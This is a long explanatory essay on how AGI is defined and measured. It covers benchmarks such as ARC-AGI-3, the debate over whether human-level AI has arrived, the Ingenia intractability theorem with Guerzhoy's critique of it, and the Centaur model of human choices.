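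"People can solve every game" means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The foundation kept games that met this threshold, and six or more people finished many of them. The human baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. Because it excludes people who got stuck, the baseline is better than a typical tester would manage.

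Efficiency here means using few moves. A machine can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, although the foundation says that testing a leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If we measured efficiency by energy or money instead, a machine that needed fewer moves than people could still be much less efficient than them.

### What the human standard leaves out

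Human-referenced definitions can miss abilities that no person has. Goldfeder and colleagues object that many such abilities are important. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture by splitting into 64 copies and combining the results an hour later. No person can do this, so psychologists have had no reason to design a test for it. The scoring can also hide a machine's advantages. In Hendrycks and colleagues' system, superhuman mathematics gets the same ten points as educated-adult mathematics. In ARC-AGI-3, efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human baseline adds nothing to the score.

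The standard may also include abilities that matter less for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues include simple reaction time and keeping to a musical beat in their test battery, so a system that designed excellent medicines but couldn't follow a rhythm would not meet their definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems, which probably also have cognitive processes that people lack.

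How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. If we want to know when a machine could take over whatever a person does, we should look for things people can do that it can't. Those gaps are less useful for predicting when AI will transform medicine or become dangerous, because a system with a few extraordinary abilities could do either long before it matches people at everything.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

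In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think we should judge machines as we judge one another, by conversation and problem solving, without inspecting their inner workings. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.

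Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in a summary for the University of California. A system at the Turing-test tier has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that this is already more than we ask of individual people.

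The evidence for the third tier has grown since then, at least in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes among its examples of recent AI progress a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis extends a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers.

Chen and colleagues answer several objections by narrowing what intelligence requires. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main replies and criticism from readers, many of them philosophers. One objection is that language models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that this reflects an anthropocentric bias, since we would call an alien intelligent even if it could talk to us only by radio. Daniel Story finds this puzzling, because their own definition refers to what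 humans can do. Such an alien might be intelligent, but if controlling a body involves cognitive tasks, there are human cognitive tasks it can't do. The words "almost all" in their definition may allow this exception, but they would need to say how much a system can lack and still qualify.

Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of their chess, but Chollet would ask which of them would do better at a game neither has seen, and the answer is probably the faster learner. The disagreement is about whether general intelligence means having many abilities or being good at acquiring new ones, so showing that a model has one more ability, for example by winning another olympiad medal, wouldn't settle it.

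They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but didn't seek them out, and acknowledge that even AI agents typically act only after a user sets a task. This view may be reasonable, but it is incompatible with OpenAI's definition, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

### The replies in *Nature* and elsewhere

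Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a 2026 letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has historically meant. They say the term originally referred to robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that later authors weakened it to mean success on benchmarks or at economically useful work.

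The history only partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Their view is close to the definition in Goertzel's early book on the subject (quoted by Burnell and colleagues), which includes learning to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. But Gubrud's older definition, from 1997, describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Practical usefulness in place of people was therefore part of the idea from the beginning.

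Their objection to benchmarks is stronger. Developers can train a model on questions that closely resemble a test, and the model may then do worse in ordinary use than its score suggests. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. They also dismissed AI's mathematical results at the time as mostly rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That last point has held up poorly, because AI later produced a result on the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem.

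Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models and people often reached the same verdict using different criteria, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence that the models weren't human-like. Whether it also shows that they weren't human-level depends on the tasks being counted, because the models did about as well as people at labelling the sources but worse at recognising when they didn't know, which Burnell and colleagues would test under metacognition.

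The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing in the Daily Nous discussion, goes further and denies that any behaviour could be enough. He argues that a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Legg and Hutter would, however, just as they would call a table of AIXI's actions intelligent. Maudlin's example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence as we ordinarily understand it. It is less clear that the example should make us doubt that actual models are intelligent, because a table could contain a new proof only if someone had already found it.

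In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we shouldn't treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. On Vannacci's view, AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism can't explain. This seems to me the wrong test of intelligence, because neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour just as fully, and that wouldn't make people less intelligent.

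Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim that AGI has arrived back to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) instead criticises the question of whether AGI has arrived. It objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

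### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The strongest recent evidence against calling current AI human-level comes from Kelly and colleagues at Google, who tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. In one, the model had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

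The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. But the prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the average for those five models fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. So the models could do these tasks, but not every time. This matters for long jobs because a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake.

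The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that people would find shocking. People also miscount mugs occasionally, so a fair comparison needs to measure how consistently they answer the same questions, not just whether most people can answer them. The weakness may also be temporary. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models improved significantly on the questions over six months.

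About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found much larger visual weaknesses. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right, and the best score for visual reasoning was 50%. GPT-6 Astra was better overall than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour. A definition that requires human-level vision therefore needs to specify the test questions, since a model could look nearly perfect on one benchmark and poor on another.

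### New games

Scores on unfamiliar games changed fastest. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

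Which score we should use depends on what we are testing. The foundation keeps its official set-up plain because software around a model can contain a human designer's solution. In an early trial, special software raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use the whole system. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Software that only preserves a model's reasoning between moves seems easier to defend than software with strategies for particular games, since people also remember what they were thinking between moves.

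The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The model's score of 70.3% falls short of the foundation's human baseline, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scores 48%. If that estimate holds for the same games, the model beat the average tester even on the standard set-up.

### The same results under different definitions

| Whose standard | Evidence that matters most | Does current AI meet it? |
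|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Expert-level results in many subjects | Yes, since at least February 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57% for GPT-5, with no points for storing memories | GPT-5 did not |
| Burnell and colleagues, median on every faculty | Poor counting and visual reasoning | Uncertain, but vision alone could rule it out |
| *ARC-AGI-3*, human efficiency at new games | 100% on the adapted set-up, 70.3% on the standard one | Only on the adapted set-up |
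| OpenAI's Charter | Autonomy and the share of all paid work | Probably not |

Morris and colleagues' scale could lead to a more favourable answer than Burnell and colleagues' framework, even though both come from Google DeepMind. A system at the scale's Competent level has to match skilled adults at most tasks, so it could be bad at counting objects in pictures and still qualify. Marcus has defined AGI as having "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". On that definition, the drop from about 97% to 86% on easy questions could matter more than a proof of a famous conjecture.

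The verdict on OpenAI's definition is the hardest to check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research that found AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The better reason for doubt is that the definition covers physical work and requires a high degree of autonomy, which olympiads and puzzle games don't test.

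## How is it argued that human-like AI cannot be learned from data?

In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues argued that nobody can build human-like AI in a realistic amount of time by training it on examples of human behaviour. They agree that a program that behaves like a person could exist, because they accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation.

The argument consists of a theorem about a learning problem and several conclusions about AI drawn from it. Someone could accept the theorem and reject some or all of the conclusions.

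### The target

Van Rooij and colleagues see domain generality as the distinguishing feature of human cognition. A chess program deals with a fixed board, a few kinds of piece and a short list of rules, whereas a person can play chess, work out why the opponent stormed out of the room, and use the episode in a novel years later. AGI, as they use the term, would also be able to apply any belief to any new problem. Cognitive scientists have long thought that this ability is what makes human thinking so hard to explain or reproduce.

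The argument represents human behaviour mathematically as a distribution, D, of situations and the responses people give to them. The responses can come from one person or any finite group. AGI is then a program whose behaviour approximates D.

This makes the target human-like rather than human-level, because a program gets credit only for responses that a person might give, and even an excellent answer counts as a failure if no human would think of it.

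### What the imaginary engineer gets for free

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who is trying to build such a program under ideal conditions.

| | Dr. Ingenia | Real engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unbiased samples of human behaviour, free of errors | Mostly material from the internet, often without its context |
| Records | The exact situation behind each response | Often no knowledge of who responded, or to what |
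| Methods | Any learning method, present or future, at no cost | The methods that people have invented so far |
| Existence | A guarantee that a suitable program exists | No guarantee |

Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia these advantages to strengthen their argument. They reason that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for engineers with worse data and fewer methods.

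Ingenia also chooses what kind of program to look for, such as neural networks. The only condition is that the chosen kind must include simple neural networks, logic circuits or something equivalent. Van Rooij and colleagues think a stronger condition would be reasonable, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but their proof doesn't need it.

Ingenia may even assume that every candidate program runs quickly. Finding the right program would still take too long, so the theorem would hold even if all human cognition were tractable, as van Rooij has argued elsewhere that it is.

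### AI-by-Learning, stated exactly

Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. The formal version uses strings of binary digits for both situations and behaviours:

- n is the length of a situation in bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, each a string of some fixed length.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. It is always smaller than B, and it has the same size in every situation.
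- K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia has room to store.
- ε(n) is how much better than chance the program has to be.
- δ(n) is how likely Ingenia's method has to be to produce such a program.

Ingenia receives the number K and a way of drawing samples from D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

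The left side is the probability that the program's response to a randomly drawn situation is one a person might give. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The two margins, ε(n) and δ(n), can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial, so 1/n and 1/n² are allowed but 1/2ⁿ is too small.

This is a very weak requirement. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and in each situation four of them are ones a human might choose. Random choice succeeds 0.39% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long (n = 100) and ε is 1/n², the program has to succeed only 0.40% of the time. It could respond in a way no human would in more than 99.5% of situations and still pass. If δ is 1/n, Ingenia's method can also produce a useless program in 99 attempts out of 100.

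The program doesn't have to match how often people give each response either. A chess program that always captures a knight gets full credit even if many players would retreat. Stockfish would easily meet a standard of this kind, because it matched at least a third of human moves, while a random choice among 30 legal moves would match about 3%.

The requirement is demanding in one respect, however, because Ingenia's method has to work for every distribution that a fast program could generate, whether or not anyone behaves that way. Guerzhoy (2024) objects on these grounds, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, that the proof isn't about human behaviour.

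### Perfect or no better than chance

To prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, which translates one problem into another, as in standard NP-hardness proofs. They start from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem they describe as somewhat unnatural and not specially connected to human cognition.

Imagine a machine with a button. Each press produces a string of n binary digits and a label, which is either 0 or 1. We also get a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

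- Perfect: some fast program of at most k bits always predicts the label correctly.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts the label noticeably better than a coin toss.

The question is which case holds. "Noticeably" has a precise meaning. For strings of 10,000 digits, for example, the best short program in the chance case might beat a coin toss by at most 1/2¹⁰⁰.

Although these two cases are far apart, we can't distinguish them just by looking at the samples, because they differ in whether a good short program exists, and there are 2ᵏ strings of k bits to search. If we try a million programs and all fail, we may be in the chance case or may not have tried the right program yet.

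Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. About three decades earlier, Ker-I Ko had asked how hard this problem is and shown that a large family of standard proof techniques could not establish its NP-hardness.

### Where the difficulty comes from

In the perfect case of Hirahara's proof, the label follows a simple rule, which picks out some of the digits and gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. Suppose the strings 110 and 011 have the label 1, and 111 has the label 0. The only such rule that fits picks out the first and third digits.

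Each sample gives an equation, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving such equations, quickly finds a rule that fits, even with thousands of digits. But that rule may be long. For strings of 1,000 digits, writing down a rule can take 1,000 bits, one for each digit to show whether it counts. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "use every third digit". Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a short program can compute a rule that fits the samples.

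Roughly speaking, the proof works by encrypting the labels. A program can predict them only if it contains enough of the keys. The keys are random and can't be compressed, so a short program has room for only a few. It can therefore predict the labels only if a few keys are enough. Suppose that reading the labels requires key A or B, key B or C, and key C or D. Then two keys are enough, such as B and C. With thousands of keys and conditions, it can be hard to work out whether a few are enough, because finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard.

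The result doesn't depend on an exact limit on length. In Hirahara's version of the chance case, programs fail even when they are longer than k by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n.

NP-hardness is much harder to prove if the learner may return a program of any practical length, and Hirahara described serious obstacles to such a proof in 2022. But computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, if certain kinds of cryptography are secure, there are distributions that no fast learner can learn, even without a strict length limit. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, the general point that a simple rule can exist and still be infeasible to learn does not depend on the length limit.

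Hirahara's result also needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The translation in the proof makes random choices, so a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance would yield, for every problem in NP, a tractable method that uses random choices and is right with high probability. To conclude that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, we have to assume that at least one problem in NP has no such method. Most computer scientists would accept this too.

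### The proof of the Ingenia theorem

Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so chance is 50%.
2. Run Ingenia's method on samples from the machine. It returns a program.
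3. Test that program on fresh samples. They need to be fresh because a program could have memorised the labels it was trained on.
4. Repeat these steps many times and keep the program with the best test score.
5. Answer "perfect" if its score is clearly better than chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method must sometimes return a program that beats chance by at least ε, because solving AI-by-Learning requires this. The returned program doesn't have to be perfect. In the chance case, no program within the length limit is noticeably better than a coin toss, so whatever the method returns will almost certainly fail the test. The method might instead run forever, since there is nothing for it to find, but we can stop it once it exceeds its usual time limit.

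Suppose ε is 0.1 and we test a program on 1,000 fresh samples. A program from a successful run gets at least 600 right on average, while a worthless one gets about 500, so we set the threshold halfway between, at 550. Scores typically vary by chance by about 16 samples, which is one standard deviation. The threshold is about three standard deviations from both 500 and 600, so the chance of misjudging either kind of program is less than one in a thousand.

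We have to repeat the procedure because it may succeed only occasionally. If δ is 0.05, one run in twenty produces a good program, and the chance of having no good program after 100 runs is about 0.6%. But testing 100 programs also makes it more likely that a bad one scores well by luck. If all of them do no better than guessing, the chance that at least one scores at least 55% on a test of 1,000 samples is roughly 8%. Doubling the test to 2,000 samples reduces this to less than one in 2,000.

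The example also shows why ε can't be too small. The number of test samples we need grows with 1/ε². If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.1, we need about 100,000 samples for the same confidence, which is still practical. If ε is 1/2¹⁰⁰, we need more than 10⁶¹ samples. As long as ε and δ shrink no faster than 1 over a polynomial, the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

Ingenia's method would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, and with it every problem in NP. To find out whether some of a hundred numbers add up to a given total, we could translate the question into strings and labels, present them to Ingenia's method as human behaviour, and see whether the resulting program did better than chance. Since almost nobody believes that all such problems are tractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist. This result is the Ingenia theorem, which they state as "AI-by-Learning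 is intractable".

No method can meet Ingenia's low standard in polynomial time for every distribution that a fast program could generate, even when a short, fast program would get everything right. Better data wouldn't help, since Ingenia's data are already perfect. A cleverer learning method wouldn't help either, because the proof doesn't assume anything about how the method works.

### Is AGI inevitable?

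Van Rooij and colleagues first infer that AGI is not inevitable. They describe building human-like AI as a search through a space of possible programs. They argue that to say such a search is bound to succeed in practice, we would need a tractable procedure that provably finds what we are looking for, and they take the theorem to show that no such procedure exists.

This is the most modest of their conclusions. A search can succeed without a guarantee that it will, just as people often find good solutions to particular instances of NP-hard problems. So even if AI-by-Learning correctly describes what AI companies are doing, it doesn't follow that they will fail.

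Van Rooij and colleagues also make a much stronger prediction, that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, by van Rooij and Guest, claims that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

The theorem describes how the required time grows as situations get longer, if the method has to cope with every distribution. It gives no dates and no probability that any engineering project will succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations. To make a forecast from the theorem, they need to add that real human situations are complex enough, and human behaviour hard enough to learn, for the growth to matter. These claims may seem plausible for the whole of human life, but the proof does not establish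 them.

### Are present systems decoys?

Companies have had limited time to train their models, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing systems can't have solved the learning problem. They call these systems "decoys", meaning that they look human-like but fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. Better scores don't change this, they argue, because a system will still be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves.

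A large number of errors can still mean a low error rate. If situations are 100 bits long, a program that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸, but someone who met those situations at random would see a mistake only once in a hundred. Van Rooij and colleagues make the stronger claim that the errors can't be kept small. That would follow if human behaviour were one of the distributions on which every tractable method fails.

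They also expect careful tests to expose the decoys, and write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. As evidence, they cite Dentella and colleagues, who tested language models on less common aspects of language and found them insensitive to the underlying meaning. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that abilities that seemed to emerge as models grew often came from the researchers' choice of metric.

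These findings fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for the theorem's relevance. A model with too little training or a poor design would fail the same tests even if human behaviour were easy to learn. The studies also date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. If a model does pass a test, supporters of the prediction can always reply that the test wasn't critical enough. The prediction would be easier to assess if they specified in advance which tests a human-like system would have to pass.

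Van Rooij and Guest allow that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", so Maia's success at predicting human chess moves doesn't contradict their view. They deny that any system can mimic people across the whole range of things people do.

### Could engineers build it piece by piece?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building human-like AI in pieces would not make the problem tractable. Suppose one team built a model of language, another a model of vision and a third a model of planning, and then someone combined them. If building every piece and combining them were both tractable, the two stages together would be a tractable way of building the whole, which contradicts the theorem. At least one stage must therefore be intractable.

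The argument is valid if the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole, but it doesn't show which stage is the problem. It could hold even if every separate ability can be modeled well, because there may be no feasible way to combine the models.

Van Rooij and colleagues do think the individual abilities are out of reach, but for a different reason. They argue that abilities such as language, reasoning and perception are already domain-general, because they work in an unlimited range of situations. To follow a conversation about a chess player who stormed out, we may need to know about chess, pride and the history of a friendship. If so, a model of language would need much of a whole mind's knowledge and flexibility, and learning it would raise the same difficulty.

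### Building and explaining

Van Rooij and colleagues' final conclusion is about how scientists should study the mind. They oppose what they call makeism, the view that building cognition in a computer is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that we can't explain cognition without building it. Both views seem promising only if building cognition is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues trace the assumption that it is feasible to the early decades of AI, when Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

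They want to keep using computational ideas to test theories of cognition. If a theory says that people reason by solving a problem that turns out to be intractable, something is probably wrong with the theory. Researchers can look for the smallest change that makes the problem tractable while preserving the original idea, and they can do this with pen and paper, without building anything that reasons. Simulations can also help, for example by testing whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain effect, as long as nobody mistakes the simulation for the mind.

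Another argument against makeism doesn't depend on the theorem. Many different procedures can sort a list of names, and they all produce the same sorted list, so we can't tell from the list which procedure someone used. Similarly, a machine could behave exactly as people do but work differently inside. Van Rooij and Guest compare such a machine to a tide table. A tide table predicts the tides without explaining them, and people could predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them.

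Guest also warned, in an interview with Radboud University, that scientists who leave theoretical work to AI may get stuck in existing theories and fail to train the next generation. This concern would apply even if AI-by-Learning were easy. A perfect imitation of human behaviour might be very useful to psychologists, who could run experiments on it that would be impractical or unethical with people, but they would still have to work out why it behaved as it did.

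## Does that proof concern human behaviour at all?

The Ingenia theorem is about learners that must handle every distribution a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is only one distribution, and a learner that handles it may be useless for most others. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, therefore argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved what they set out to prove. He posted his objection as a preprint in 2024, and it was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the same journal as their paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

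### Where the meaning of D changes

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of situations and the behaviours people might display in them. With D understood this way, their proof would go as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, can learn D, the distribution of human behaviour.
2. Take any instance of the intractable problem Perfect-vs-Chance. It comes with its own distribution of strings and labels, which van Rooij and colleagues also call D.
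3. Run M on samples from this distribution.
4. Whether the returned program beats chance settles the instance. Since no fast method can do this for every instance, M can't exist.

The trouble is in step 3. If all we know about M is that it learns human behaviour, we have no reason to expect it to work on encrypted labels. To justify running it on them, we would have to suppose in step 1 that M works for every distribution. Guerzhoy quotes the appendix of the original paper as supposing exactly this, that M learns "regardless of the distribution". With that supposition the proof can go through, but it establishes a different claim:

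- **Proved:** for every fast learner, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- **Needed:** there is one distribution, human behaviour, on which every fast learner fails.

A proof that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that a particular case of it is hard. Showing that requires examining the case itself. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, which is NP-hard in general but easy whenever each condition involves at most two of the values.

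This also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one Dr. Ingenia faces under ideal conditions. Van Rooij and colleagues made that task easier by providing perfect data and setting a low standard, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on distributions that may have nothing to do with people.

Another problem is that any single distribution a program can generate has a fast learner, which ignores the data and prints the right program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but a problem is tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. So if D stands for human behaviour alone, learning it can't be intractable in the technical sense. A repaired theorem would need to cover a family of distributions, such as all the ways that human-like creatures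 might behave, and show that no single fast learner works for the whole family.

### The same proof with photographs

Guerzhoy shows that there is an error in the argument by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the photographs as the situations and the labels as the behaviours. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour except that a fast program could generate it, so it also applies to the labels and implies that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to label ImageNet photographs in 2012.

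Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example than ImageNet, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the pixels, yet the same argument would imply that even this task is intractable to learn. He gives this example because someone might reply that ImageNet really is intractable and that the researchers succeeded anyway, as people sometimes do with particular instances of hard problems.

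The example refutes the inference from the theorem to any particular task, but not the theorem itself, which is about all distributions at once. Human behaviour is surely far more complicated than brightness, and Van Rooij and colleagues could say so in reply. But they would then need an argument from that complexity, and the proof doesn't contain one.

### What a repair would need

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour. The condition that a fast program could generate it is far too weak to serve as one. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, photographs of the natural world have a layered structure, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. A distribution can satisfy the condition without having any of these regularities.

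Guerzhoy mentions responses generated by a cryptographic hash function, which quickly scrambles text in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Distributions of such responses can be impossible to learn in practice, but nobody has shown that they arise naturally in human behaviour.

A repaired proof would also have to address inductive bias. The existing proof covers learners with every possible bias, but only because it requires each of them to handle every distribution. Once D is limited to human behaviour, a learner might succeed by making the right assumptions about people. Convolutional networks, the kind Krizhevsky and colleagues used, did well on photographs partly because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, and argues only that nobody has proved this. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that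 nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

One could also try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Suppose a spy encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits that the spy combines with the message and never uses again. Without the pad, the encrypted messages look completely random, so no program can learn to predict them. This human behaviour is unlearnable, but only because we left the pad out of the data. Guerzhoy argues that anyone can make a learning problem impossible by choosing what to leave out. A successful repair would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting in itself.

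Even that might not be enough, because Ingenia's standard is so low that a program could fail on every encrypted message and still meet it by doing well in ordinary conversation.

### Is human behaviour close to arbitrary?

Van Rooij and colleagues emphasise that people can in principle produce infinitely many thoughts and sentences. If almost any distribution could turn up in human behaviour, the gap between human and arbitrary distributions would hardly matter. But unlimited behaviour can still follow a pattern, just as one short rule solves infinitely many addition problems. People also predict one another well enough to hold conversations and drive in traffic, which would be very hard if human behaviour were close to arbitrary.

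Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different argument from open-endedness. They say that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture, and that the environments people cope with are non-ergodic, which roughly means that past averages needn't hold in the future. This could be a serious obstacle for real engineers, because the target distribution might change after training. However, it can't repair the Ingenia theorem, which assumes that Ingenia draws samples from a fixed distribution and that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith would accept neither assumption.

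Van Rooij and colleagues could also appeal to their point that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, someone could work through an encryption procedure by hand, and even the hardest distributions would be part of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, the learning problem may become much easier. In long multiplication, for example, each digit follows from a few digits already on the page. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may be as artificial as predicting the spy's messages without the pad. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures. They may follow only procedures that are known or close to known ones, and a learner might find code for these in its training data.

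The defence also relies on what people could do, but D gives the probabilities of actual situations and responses, and people rarely encrypt strings by hand. When people do follow a procedure, they have usually just read or heard the instructions. If the situation includes those instructions, a program can follow them too and doesn't have to discover the procedure from examples.

A third defence is that intractability concerns growth, and real situations are large. But size alone doesn't make a task hard. Doubling the number of pixels in an image only doubles the work of averaging its brightness. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe how fully general solutions scale as problems grow. That goes too far, since a hardness result can be a good reason to stop looking for a general method.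 But the post is right that such results don't show whether a particular task has regularities that a learner can use.

It is also unclear what D would be if n grew without limit. Nobody could take in a situation that needs a thousand years of reading, so beyond some length there are no human responses to imitate.

### Is the definition circular?

AI-by-Learning counts a response as right if a person might give it, so people meet the standard by definition. Even a tired driver who misses a turning or a chess player who blunders meets it. This doesn't make the theorem invalid, because it may still be hard to build a machine that responds as people do.

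Meeting the proof's standard isn't evidence of general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues describe AGI as able to apply any belief to any new problem, but their formal problem doesn't require this. The proof would be the same if the set of right responses contained whatever pigeons might do. The theorem therefore can't show that the generality of human thought makes human behaviour hard to learn. Until someone can describe human behaviour mathematically, the best evidence about whether machines can learn it comes from trying to train them to do so.

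### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried this with psychology experiments. They collected 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as ordinary text. The tasks included gambling on slot machines, remembering things, sorting objects into categories and planning several steps ahead.

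Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable parameters, to predict each choice from everything before it. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The resulting model, Centaur, took about five days to train on one graphics processor.

For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. The table converts their averages into percentages (geometric means). A model that always gave two options equal chances would score 50%.

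| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

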